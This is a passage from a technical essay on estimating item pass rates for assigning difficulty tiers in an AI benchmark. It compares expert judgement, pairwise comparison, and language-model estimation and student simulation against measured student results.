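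The choice of response probability can substantially change an item's place on the scale. One task in the 1992 literacy survey asked adults to interpret the instructions in an appliance warranty. Kolstad places this task at 208 for a response probability of 35%, 237 for 50%, 255 for 65% and 275 for 80%. An adult who scores 260 therefore counts as able to do the task at 65% but not at 80%, the level the survey used.

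Changing the convention can also reverse the order of two items if the chance of success rises faster with ability on one than on the other. Finding a fact in a sports article is easier than underlining a sentence that explains an action under the 80% convention (210 against 224), but slightly harder under the 50% convention (171 against 169). Such reversals cannot occur in the Rasch model because all its items have equally steep curves.

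The choice of convention had a large effect on the survey's headline results. Kolstad recalculated the level boundaries for each convention, keeping the kinds of task in each level about the same. At 80%, 47% of American adults were in the bottom two levels and 3% were in the top one. At 50%, 22% were in the bottom two and 24% were in the top one.

The choice of convention has often depended on which one gave usable results. Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, recounts that NAEP began with 80%, found that too few mathematics items reached the top level, and chose a value midway between 80% and 50%. A technical argument for about 65% is that a correct answer to an open question is most informative at the point where two-thirds of students get it right. But counting the information from wrong answers too lowers the best value to about 50%. Kolstad concludes that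 theory doesn't settle the matter, though he favors 50%.

The response probability also affects the bookmark method, a common way to set cut scores. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP AL Validity Argument Report* lists it among the methods behind NAEP's achievement levels. Judges receive a booklet of items in order of difficulty, and each places a bookmark between the items that a student at a given level should be able to answer and those the student would not. The scale location at the bookmark becomes that judge's cut score, and the panel recommends the average. In Kolstad's illustration, the same lower bookmark gives a cut score of 175 at a response probability of 65% and 162 at 50%, and the same upper bookmark gives 286 at 65% and 252 at 50%.

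A developer could set tiers with the bookmark method by ordering items by pass rate and asking lecturers to mark where one tier should end. The pass rate at the bookmark is then the cut point, and the developer doesn't need a response probability. The response probability matters again if the developer takes difficulty levels from an existing exam programme, because a location on such a scale is easy to mistake for a pass rate. Kolstad points out that The New York Times made roughly this mistake with the literacy survey. 72% of adults answered the appliance task correctly, but only 52% scored high enough to have an 80% chance of doing so.

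### Publishing the pass rate beside the tier

Sorting items into tiers exaggerates some differences and erases others. On BoostQA's scale, items that 49% and 51% of students would pass get different labels, while items at 51% and 79% get the same one. In logits, the second gap is 16 times as large as the first.

The PISA 2012 mathematics test contains pairs like these. Its boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is at 420.1 points, so a question about choosing a garage design, at 419.6, and one about reading a bar chart, at 428.2, are in different levels. A second garage question at 687.3 and a question about a revolving door at 840.3 are both in Level 6, although they are about two and a half normal level widths apart. Readers can see this because the OECD publishes the difficulty of these questions as well as the boundaries.

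Benchmark developers should publish each item's pass rate next to its tier. No set of cut points is the right one, and readers who have the pass rates can apply their own. Researchers can also use the pass rates to put items from two benchmarks into common tiers, as long as the reference groups are comparable, and to check whether a result holds when a boundary moves by a few percentage points. If a model's apparent weakness on challenge items disappears when the cut point moves from 30% to 33%, the weakness was probably due to where the boundary was set.

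A pass rate such as 51% looks more precise than it is, especially if it comes from a few dozen students or from an estimate, and this is the main objection to publishing it. But a tier label based on that figure has the same error and also hides whether the item was close to a boundary. It is better to publish the pass rate with the number of students, or to mark it as an estimate. For multiple-choice items, readers also need the number of options to correct for guessing.

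## Estimating pass rates by expert judgement

A developer needs a pass rate for every question before applying cut points, but students have not answered most newly written questions. The traditional substitute for testing students is to ask people who teach the subject what share of students would get each question right. This takes hours rather than weeks, but in most studies the estimates were too inaccurate to place individual questions reliably in the right tier.

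### The procedure

The developer first recruits several judges who know both the subject and the students. The judges agree on a description of the reference group and the test conditions, and look at a few example items with known pass rates to get a sense of the range. Each judge then independently estimates the pass rate for every item. Next, the group compares the estimates and discusses the items on which they differ most, and each judge makes a second estimate. The developer averages the second estimates for each item and, to estimate how many labels are wrong, checks the averages against measured pass rates for some items whose results the judges haven't seen.

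According to the review in *Teachers' and Students' Perceptions of Assessments* (van de Watering and van der Rijt, 2006), earlier research supports several of these steps. Judges were more accurate when they had information about the students and their earlier results, defined the group before they started, could discuss that group while estimating, and had more training.

Judges have to work independently in the first round because they can pick up each other's mistakes in discussion. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (Bejar, 1983), four test developers at ETS rated items before and after discussing them. They agreed more closely afterwards, but Bejar warns that shared errors could explain part of the increase.

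### The Angoff method

The established form of this procedure is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and which exam bodies use to set pass marks. Judges imagine a minimally competent candidate, someone just good enough to pass, and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. Each judge's estimates add up to a score, and the average of these scores is the pass mark, as Bramley (2020) explains in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*. On a five-item test with average estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the pass mark would be 3 out of 5.

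Angoff also proposed a simpler version, which Impara and Plake (1997) discuss in *Standard-Setting*. Judges decide only whether the candidate would get the item right. This is easier, but a yes or no is too coarse for sorting items into five tiers.

To use the Angoff method for tiers, a developer has to ask the judges to imagine typical students instead of minimally competent candidates. Suppose the minimally competent candidate is one logit below a typical student in ability. If this candidate has a 20% chance of answering an item correctly, about 40% of typical students would pass it, so an unconverted Angoff estimate would put the item in BoostQA's challenge tier instead of its improvement tier.

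Sorting items into tiers also requires more accurate estimates than setting a pass mark. A pass mark is based on the sum of the judges' estimates, so underestimating one item's difficulty can offset overestimating another's. With tiers, both items can end up in the wrong one.

### How accurate the judges are

Even teachers who know the students well find it hard to estimate how many will answer a question correctly. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers' estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for borderline students, but not very accurate for either.

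University teachers did no better in van de Watering and van der Rijt's own study. They correctly estimated the difficulty of only a small proportion of the items and overestimated it for most. In the earlier research that the two reviewed, teachers tended to overestimate the difficulty of easy items and underestimate that of hard ones.

Bramley describes the same pattern, in which judges' estimates are less spread out than the real pass rates. This is a particular problem for the outer tiers. If judges halve every item's distance from 50%, their estimates run only from 25% to 75%, and BoostQA's basic and extreme tiers will both be empty. Bramley credits Humphry, Heldsinger and Andrich with one remedy, which is to stretch the estimates back out, assuming that judges are right on average about items that half the candidates pass. But stretching also magnifies random errors, so it makes the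 estimates worse if the judges can't put the items in roughly the right order.

Studies differ widely in how well judges ordered items by difficulty. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. Estimates pooled across judges correlated with measured difficulty at 0.72 to 0.83 in one study and at about 0.78 in Impara and Plake's. Individual judges' correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 in one study and from 0.03 to 0.80 in another.

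These correlations can make judges look more accurate than they are. If the pass rates in a test have a standard deviation of $s$ and the estimates correlate with them at $r$, the typical error that remains, even after the best possible linear rescaling, is about

$$s\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Bramley considers a correlation of 0.6 representative of published Angoff studies. At that value, the judges' typical error would be 80% of the error from guessing the average pass rate for every item. If pass rates have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the judges would reduce the typical error from 22 points to about 18.

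Correlations also rise when a test contains a wider range of difficulty, because trivial items are easy to tell from very hard ones. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, recalculated the errors of several earlier studies. A study with a correlation of about 0.8 had a typical error of 18.9 points, while another with a correlation of only 0.18 had a typical error of 16.9 points.

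### Three professors and 112 exam questions

*NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Groningen, provides the most direct evidence on university questions. It uses 112 true/false questions from past exams in two courses, 59 from an undergraduate course on neural networks and 53 from a master's course on advanced machine learning. Each exam had between 20 and 119 students, and all but two had more than 100. With 100 students, chance typically moves a measured pass rate by no more than about five percentage points.

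Three professors estimated what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. All were qualified to teach the courses but had never done so. They saw the correct answers and one example question with its true pass rate. The task took them two and a quarter hours on average. The third professor skipped 22 questions because they lacked the specific knowledge needed.

Zotos and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini models the same instructions as the professors. Separately, they had nine language models try to answer each question, and recorded how much probability each model assigned to its answer and whether it changed its answer when the options swapped places. They then trained regressors, statistical models that predict a number, to estimate pass rates from these signs of uncertainty. Their baseline was to predict the mean pass rate of the training questions for every question.

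| Method | Neural networks: error | Neural networks: rank correlation | Machine learning: error | Machine learning: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | 0.336 | −0.01 | 0.357 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | 0.245 | −0.01 | 0.185 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.184 | 0.21 | 0.193 | 0.22 |
| Average of the professors | 0.234 | −0.02 | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one question at a time | 0.192 | 0.28 | 0.165 | 0.35 |
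| Always guessing the mean | 0.174 | none | 0.126 | none |
| Regressor using model uncertainty | 0.148 | 0.81 | 0.107 | 0.58 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, so 0.184 means a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. Every professor had a larger error than the baseline. Their average estimate for each exam was correct to within one percentage point, but they could barely tell which questions were harder. They rarely estimated a pass rate below 50%, although fewer than half of students passed some misleading questions.

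Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in early 2025, ordered the questions better than any of the professors, but its error was also above the baseline. It did worse when it was given all the questions at once.

The support vector regressor in the table did much better, but the evidence for it is weak. Zotos and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions, which left about 12 test questions in one course and 11 in the other. With so few, the true rank correlation behind the measured 0.81 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, and the measured 0.58 could reflect almost no relationship. The baseline was tested on the same small sets, while the professors' errors cover every question they rated, so comparing the two is also rough.

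A low error doesn't guarantee useful tiers. Guessing the mean pass rate for every question can give a low error, but it puts every question in the same tier. The regressor's estimates also stayed close to the mean, so it would probably put very easy and very hard questions in the same tier even when it ranked them correctly.

For the professors, the size of the errors is the bigger problem. The following table gives the share of items that would get the wrong label in a tier with a neighbor on each side, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and that the items are spread evenly across the tier.

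| Width of the tier | Smallest professor error (18.4 points) | Largest professor error (35.7 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 79% | 89% |
| 20 points | 60% | 78% |
| 30 points | 46% | 68% |

BoostQA's improvement and challenge tiers are each 20 points wide, so even the smallest error would put most of their items in the wrong tier. The extreme tier is only 10 points wide, but an estimate that is too low can't move an item out of it, so the smallest error would mislabel about 39% of its items.

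The professors might have done better if they had taught these courses, but Impara and Plake's teachers weren't very accurate even when estimating their own students' results.

### Agreement and the number of judges

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong about how students will perform. In Groningen, the professors' estimates correlated moderately with each other but had little relation to the students' results. The professors apparently shared an idea of what ought to be difficult.

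In Bejar's study, four experts with between 3 and 20 years of experience trained for 21 hours on items from a test of written English. During the first nine hours, their combined ratings never reached a correlation of 0.50 with the measured difficulties. In a final session they rated 100 new items, using a table of the average difficulty of each type of error. Their agreement was 0.95 for one half of the items and 0.91 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Bejar concluded that their ratings still fell well short of the accuracy needed to replace a trial with students.

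Agreement also limits the benefit of adding judges. If each judge's estimates correlate with the true pass rates at $r$, and any two judges' estimates correlate with each other at $a$, the average of $k$ equally variable judges correlates with the truth at

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)a}}.$$

Averaging judges' estimates reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. If each judge's estimates correlate at 0.4 with the actual pass rates, averaging ten judges raises the correlation to 0.76 when the judges correlate with each other at 0.2, but only to 0.50 when they correlate at 0.6. In the second case, adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.52. In Groningen, the averaged estimates had a lower rank correlation than the best single professor's in both courses.

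Adding judges also raises the cost. Bejar estimated that 20 judges would cost about $2,000 for a set of 50 items, half of what a real trial cost in 1981.

### Examples with known pass rates

Giving judges the pass rates of some items, often called anchor items, has had mixed results. Kolesnikova and colleagues describe two studies by Lorge and Kruglov. The first found no significant difference between judges who had these pass rates and judges who didn't. In the second, the judges' average estimates correlated with the real pass rates at 0.80 to 0.84 without anchor items and 0.85 to 0.87 with them.

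In a study by Clauser and colleagues, the correlation between judges' estimates and the results rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after the judges reviewed data on how candidates had performed. The benefit looks much larger here, but it was measured on the same items the judges had data for, so they could have improved just by moving their estimates toward the results. The increase doesn't establish that they would do better on items without data, which are the ones a developer needs help with.

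Anchor items are still worth including because they take little effort to add and can correct for judges who are consistently too optimistic or pessimistic. The developer should hold back some other items with known pass rates for the final check.

### Comparing items in pairs

Many researchers think people are better at deciding which of two items is harder than at naming a percentage. The judges compare many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. In the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a difficulty score $\beta$, and the probability that a judge picks item $i$ as harder than item $j$ is

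$$\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Judges can also rank small sets of items. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, had people from different backgrounds rank mathematics items from the SAT, a US college admission test, by difficulty in sets of seven. Their rankings were reasonably accurate, with a typical correlation of about 0.8.

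Benton found much weaker results for six British school mathematics exams, each taken by more than 5,000 candidates. The difficulty scores from pairwise comparisons correlated with the actual results at only 0.26 to 0.57, and their predictions were off by more than 20 points for around a third of the items. In most of the exams, the comparisons were about as informative as the answers of one randomly chosen candidate, and the answers of five candidates were almost certain to be more informative. Benton suggests that such studies could perhaps replace the experts with the same number of students.

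Errors on single items don't reliably cancel out over a whole exam either. Benton split one exam into random halves 100 times, and in 28 cases the half that looked harder from the comparisons was easier.

According to Kolesnikova and colleagues, no study has used the same measure of accuracy to test human judges separately on naming pass rates and on comparing pairs of items. They ran that test with three language models as the judges, on 60 primary-school mathematics items from each of six topics. The average rank correlation with measured difficulty was 0.49 when the models named a pass rate and 0.73 when they compared pairs. The gap nearly closed, to 0.67 against 0.72, when the models had two examples and the researchers also used the probabilities that the models gave to other possible answers. People may not benefit as much from comparing pairs.

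Comparing every pair of 60 items takes 1,770 comparisons, or almost five hours at ten seconds each, but a sample of the pairs can be enough. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) also used language models in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*. For a set of 1,876 algebra problems, about 36 comparisons per problem gave nearly the same scores as 200. Their scores clearly separated the easiest problems from the hardest, but the tiers used to check the scores came from human difficulty labels, not student results.

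Pairwise scores also can't be used directly as pass rates. Benton points out that they measure how likely a judge is to consider one item harder than another, not how likely a student is to answer an item correctly. A developer therefore needs some items with measured pass rates to place the cut points on the scale. Items with pass rates close to 10%, 30%, 50% and 80% would be the most useful, because judges could compare new items with them directly.

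### Expert and model ratings in QuantumBench

Benchmark developers often ask experts for a difficulty level instead of a pass rate. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses on quantum science. Three researchers in the field, who also co-wrote the benchmark, rated the questions from 1 (trivial) to 5 (challenging), skipping topics outside their expertise. Each question's label was its median rating.

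The levels describe the work of solving a problem. At level 3, for example, the solution comes to mind quickly but takes somewhat tedious steps. It presumably comes to mind much faster for a researcher than for a student who first studied the topic last month, so a level 3 question could have almost any student pass rate. No question received a final label of 5. Taking the median makes that label rare, because a question rated by all three experts gets a 5 only if at least two of them choose it.

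Minami and colleagues then had a version of GPT-5 rate the questions by the same criteria. The experts put most of them at levels 2 and 3, while the model spread them about evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. Minami and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't distinguish the middle levels and overrated the difficulty of long questions full of equations.

That may be right, but the experts could also have underestimated the difficulty. The AI models' accuracy on the benchmark doesn't settle the matter. It fell as the experts' ratings rose, but the difference between levels 2 and 3 was not statistically significant, and the models averaged only about 29% on one question the experts had rated 2. Minami and colleagues did not measure human accuracy because they could not recruit experts for every subfield. Student tiers, however, would have required students rather than experts, and having a few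 dozen students answer a sample of the questions could have indicated whose ratings were more accurate.

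## Estimating pass rates with language models

A language model can rate thousands of questions in the time a professor needs for a hundred. Developers can use a model to estimate pass rates in three ways. They can show it a question and ask what share of students would get it right. They can have it answer the question many times while imitating students of different ability, and count the correct answers. Or they can train it on questions with measured pass rates and have it predict the pass rates of other questions.

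Rank correlations between language models' estimates and student results range from about zero to 0.87, and a developer can't tell in advance where in that range a new benchmark will fall.

### How BoostQA's scorer works

Zhang and colleagues first prompted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to act as an expert in educational assessment and estimate pass rates directly. For each question, the model lists up to three core concepts and notes whether they come from one topic, several chapters or several disciplines. It then picks a level from Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills that runs from memory to evaluation. Finally, it estimates the pass rate for the reference group and assigns the matching tier.

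DeepSeek-R1 labeled 500,000 questions this way. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, to reproduce the labels. The smaller model is a trained predictor, but it learned from DeepSeek-R1's guesses, not from student results. Training on so many labels may reduce some random errors, but the model will still reproduce any systematic ones, such as a tendency to overrate questions full of equations.

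The prompt also leaves out two parts of the tier definition, the one-hour test and the possibility of guessing, although many of the questions have four options. It instructs the model to ignore any answer supplied with the question and to fix small faults, such as a missing correct option, before rating the question. When a question is faulty, the estimate is therefore for a repaired version that students would not see.

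### The validation

Zhang and colleagues describe the validation in a single sentence. Five PhD evaluators reached an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with "actual human performance metrics".

That phrase suggests exam results, but the paper doesn't describe any students sitting the questions. It doesn't give the number of students or questions, or name any universities. Most likely, the evaluators rated the difficulty of some questions, and 0.92 is the correlation between their ratings and the model's. In that case, the validation shows that the scorer agrees with experts, who, like Bejar's test developers, may misjudge how difficult questions are for students.

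A sample with equal numbers of questions from every tier would give a higher correlation than BoostQA itself, where about 57% of sampled questions fell in the two easiest tiers.

If the 0.92 correlation did come from student results, it would be the highest in this section. But with a standard deviation of 22 points in pass rates, the typical error would still be about 9 points, enough to mislabel roughly a third of the items in a tier 20 points wide.

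### Printed examples that readers can check

Some of BoostQA's sample questions are simple enough to check by hand. Five of them come from its high-difficulty generator, which had instructions to reject any question that 30% or more of the target students would pass. The source text for these five explained how to divide a four-digit number by a one-digit number.

One question is to find the remainder when 3408 is divided by 3. The digits add up to 15, a multiple of 3, so the remainder is 0. Nearly every mathematics major at a leading university would get this right, so the question belongs in the basic tier.

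Two of the others have faulty answer keys. One asks for the remainder with the smallest absolute value when 4107 is divided by 6, with negative remainders allowed. The options include both 3 and −3, which tie, but the key accepts only −3. The other starts from 6585 ÷ 5 = 1317 and asks for the largest number that can be added to 6585 without changing the quotient or the remainder. The keyed answer is 4, but adding 4 changes the remainder from 0 to 4. Faulty keys can lower a measured pass rate even when the mathematics is easy.

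Zhang and colleagues don't print the scorer's labels for these five questions, so the questions are evidence against the generator's estimates but not directly against the scorer's. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and used the same cut points, yet the scorer placed about a quarter of the generator's output in the two hardest tiers. By its estimates, the other three-quarters broke the generator's rule.

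Other printed examples do have tier labels. One "challenge" question asks which of these expressions is divisible by $3^{n+1}$ but not by $3^{n+2}$:

$$7^{2^n}-1,\qquad 4^{3^n}+1,\qquad 5^{2^n}-2,\qquad 2^{3^n}+1.$$

Students can pick the answer without the number theory needed to prove it. For $n=1$, the four values are 48, 65, 23 and 9, and only 9 is divisible by 9 but not by 27. Any student who tries $n=1$ will have the answer within a minute, so a pass rate of 10% to 30% among mathematics majors is hard to believe.

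One of the two "extreme" examples asks for the value of X, which appears nowhere else in the question. The scorer should have labeled it "other", the category for unanswerable items. Ten labeled examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but developers presumably choose examples that show their scale working well.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

The broadest test of direct estimates uses four exams with difficulty data from real test-takers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. The set included 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each tried out on more than 300 medical students, and 793 Cambridge questions on English reading. The other 2,723 came from the SAT and were labeled only as easy, medium or hard.

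| Exam | Average rank correlation | Best model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Cambridge English | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

GPT-4.1 was the best model overall. DeepSeek-R1, the source of BoostQA's labels, was one of the better models, but its correlation of 0.40 is far below 0.92. Predictions with a correlation of 0.40 reduce the typical error by only about 8% compared with guessing the average for every item.

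The models' estimates were bunched together and skewed toward "easy". They also agreed more with each other than with the students, which limits the benefit of averaging several models. Li and colleagues tested averaging by starting with the best model and adding the next best one at a time. On SAT mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models and then fell. On the medical questions, adding models made the estimates worse almost immediately. A developer without student data couldn't follow this procedure, because it requires knowing which models are best.

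Newer models have done somewhat better on medical questions. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested 12 models on 201 of the same USMLE questions and on 158 questions from PANCE, the certifying exam for American physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rank correlations, 0.44 on USMLE and 0.49 on PANCE. With 201 questions, the true USMLE correlation could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.55, so the improvement on the best earlier result of 0.36 may be partly luck.

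The newer models still underestimated how hard the questions were. Xiong and colleagues asked for a percentile, so the ratings should have averaged about 50. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25 on the USMLE and 20 on PANCE. GPT-5.6 Sol never rated a PANCE question above 58. When the researchers sorted the ratings into five bands, Claude Opus 5's agreement with the true bands was only 0.20 and 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

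*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* found similar results across several school subjects on Brazil's ENEM exam. It compared ten models on 1,031 questions, using up to eight prompts for each model. With each model's best prompt, the highest rank correlation was 0.37. The study also converted the official difficulties to a scale from 1 to 10. Guessing the average for every question gave a typical error of 1.19 on this scale, and every model did worse. A small Llama model had the lowest error of the ten, 1.40, because it gave most questions similar ratings, but its rank correlation was only 0.10.

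Much of the error came from a constant shift toward "easy". OpenAI's o3 rated the questions about three points too low on average. Adding a constant to its ratings reduced the typical error from 3.53 to 1.80 but left the order of the questions unchanged. After this correction, the models' errors ranged from 1.57 to 2.17, still above the error of 1.19 from guessing the average for every question.

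Specifying the students' country in the prompt made little difference. Across seven countries, including Finland and the Dominican Republic, four of the models' average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points, and the differences didn't consistently match real differences in performance. BoostQA's prompt specifies students at top-100 universities, but these results suggest that the model may be estimating difficulty for students in general.

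Programming exams gave much better results. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* used a model labeled GPT-5.6 Sol, accessed through a third-party service, to rate problems from Peking University exams from 1 to 5. The model's input included the problem, a reference solution, the course and the intended students. On 79 problems from 11 final exams in one course, problems rated harder tended to have lower pass rates, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.87. For 26 problems from one teacher's exams over several semesters, it was 0.83.

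It fell to 0.55 on 106 problems from 16 introductory course exams between 2008 and 2025. An exam's average rating had almost no relationship with how well its students did. Differences between the groups of students seem to have mattered more than differences between the exams.

The ratings were also not fully repeatable, even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The introductory set contained 13 groups of identical problems with identical reference code, and in five of them the ratings differed by one level, enough to change the label on a five-tier scale.

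### Simulating students

A developer can have a language model play a class of students instead of asking it for a pass rate. The share of simulated students who answer a question correctly is the estimated pass rate, and the developer can also fit a Rasch model to the answers. This method only works if the language model makes mistakes on the same questions as real students.

Strong models have trouble imitating weak students. Li and colleagues told their models to answer as students with low, average or high proficiency, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing questions right without a role and 97.8% when told to answer as a low-proficiency student.

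When the models estimated difficulty, giving them one of the same roles was as likely to make the estimates worse as better. Averaging the estimates across all the roles raised the mean rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation of students. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers might therefore give some of the same benefit.

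Simulation worked much better on American school mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten open models to simulate classes of 300 students answering 631 multiple-choice NAEP questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. Each class was 25% "below basic", 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced", and the prompt described what students at each level can do.

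Asking the models directly for pass rates was almost useless on these questions, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. Averaging simulated classes from three of Google's Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These figures are somewhat inflated because the three models were selected for performing best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models avoids this selection and still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

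Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models weaker at mathematics make better simulated students. Gemma-2-9B, which answers 72% of the questions correctly by itself, simulated students better than Qwen2.5-32B, which answers 93%. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B answer similar shares correctly (81% and 83%), yet Llama's correlations were about 0.43 and Gemma's were above 0.70. A developer would have to test several models to find a suitable one.

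Details of the simulation also affect the correlation. With Gemma-2-9B and a class of 50, giving the simulated students varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why, and they warn that the names may be activating stereotypes. Increasing the class from 50 to 300 raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.69, and most of the gain came from the first 50 extra students.

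The simulated students weren't good at reproducing real students' mistakes. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on about 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would match a third of the time. This is a concern for hard multiple-choice tiers, where very low pass rates often depend on one tempting wrong answer.

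The method also transferred poorly to 150 mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi for British middle-school students, where the rank correlation was only 0.27. Describing the students would also be harder for university questions. NAEP publishes descriptions of its achievement levels, but nothing similar exists for, say, third-year physics majors at top-100 universities.

### Training on measured pass rates

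Training a predictor on student results has produced both very good and very poor estimates. Xiong and colleagues summarize several attempts. Razavi and Powers had a language model rate 5,170 elementary-school mathematics and reading questions on features experts had helped define (20 for mathematics and 13 for reading). They then trained decision-tree models to predict difficulty from those ratings, and the predictions had a correlation of up to 0.87 with the measured difficulties.

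Ha and colleagues had more than twice as many questions, 12,038 from the USMLE, but their predictor reached only 0.32. In a 2024 competition on the public USMLE set, the best system's typical error was 0.299, about 4% lower than the 0.311 from guessing the average. More training data evidently doesn't help much if a question's text contains few clues to how students will do. The regressors in the Groningen study did better, but they were tested on only about a dozen questions per course.

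Questions with measured difficulties can also help without any training. Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred of them and had it write a guide to what makes them hard. With the guide, the model's agreement with the five true bands rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on the USMLE and from 0.16 to 0.25 on PANCE. Its rank correlations didn't improve, so it was no better at telling which of two questions was harder. The guide seems to have improved agreement by leading the model to use more of the scale.

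### Why the results differ

| Questions | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four exams, Li and colleagues | direct, average of 21 models | 0.28 |
| ENEM, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* | direct, best of ten models | 0.37 |
| USMLE and PANCE, Xiong and colleagues | direct, best of 12 models | 0.44 and 0.49 |
| Data structures exams, *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* | direct, with reference solution | 0.87 and 0.83 |
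| Introductory programming, same study | direct, with reference solution | 0.55 |
| NAEP mathematics, Acquaye and colleagues | simulated classes, three models averaged | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Eedi mathematics, same study | simulated class, one model | 0.27 |

Improvements in models explain only part of the variation. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.39 on the USMLE and 0.42 on PANCE, while a model with the same label reached 0.87 on the data structures problems.

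As with human judges, a wide range of difficulty raises the correlation. In one of the Peking exams, the pass rates of the eight problems ran from 0% to 96%, with a standard deviation of about 40 points. If the measured pass rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and the estimates add independent random errors with a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

An estimator with random errors of 25 points would reach a correlation of 0.85 on an exam like that one. On an exam whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 13 points, about the spread in the Groningen machine learning course, it would reach only 0.46. The 0.87 from Peking therefore doesn't mean the model's errors were small.

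How well a model estimates pass rates depends on the subject, because some kinds of difficulty are easier to see in the text. A programming problem and its solution show which algorithm students need and how much code they have to write. Medical questions often depend on whether students know a particular fact. One PANCE question lists several conditions in a patient's history and asks which rules out a copper IUD. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The question is easy for anyone who knows the connection, so a model that can answer it has little indication that many students will get it wrong.

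Subject alone can't explain the gap between the NAEP and Eedi results, since both sets of questions are school mathematics. The NAEP results averaged three models and the Eedi result used only one, but Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.59 to 0.73 on NAEP. Acquaye and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The Eedi questions may cover a narrower range of difficulty, or depend more on specific misconceptions that the simulated students don't share.

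Published questions may also have been in the models' training data. Memorized student results probably don't explain the NAEP findings, because the models did badly when asked for the pass rates directly. But training on the questions and answers could still affect how a simulated student responds, so a method that works on old public exams needs a separate test on newly written questions.

### Checking an estimator on a small set of measured items

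A developer can test an estimator on about 100 items whose pass rates in the reference group are known, either from past exams taken by similar students or from a new test. The developer should draw the items at random from the benchmark or comparable exams and include each main subject and question format. Choosing obviously easy and hard items would inflate the correlation between estimated and actual pass rates.

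The developer then runs the estimator on these items with the same model and prompt as for the rest of the benchmark, without giving it the measured pass rates. Running it twice shows how many tier labels change even when the inputs are identical.

Because models tend to underestimate difficulty, the next step is to correct the estimates. If $q$ is an estimated pass rate and $p$ the measured one, the developer can fit

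$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $a$ corrects a constant shift and $b$ corrects estimates that are too bunched or too spread out. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no logit, so the developer first has to move them slightly toward 50%. With $a=-1$ and $b=1$, an estimate of 80% becomes about 60%, and the item moves from BoostQA's basic tier to its standard tier.

The developer needs to test the correction on items that were not used to fit it. With 100 items, the developer can fit it on 80, test it on the other 20, and repeat until every item has been in a test group once. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* tests its corrections this way.

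Three results matter for the tiers:

- The typical error should be clearly smaller than the error from guessing the average pass rate for every item.
- The rank correlation shows whether the estimator can tell easier items from harder ones. With 100 items, a measured value of 0.60 is compatible with a true value between about 0.46 and 0.71. With 30 items, the range is about 0.31 to 0.79.
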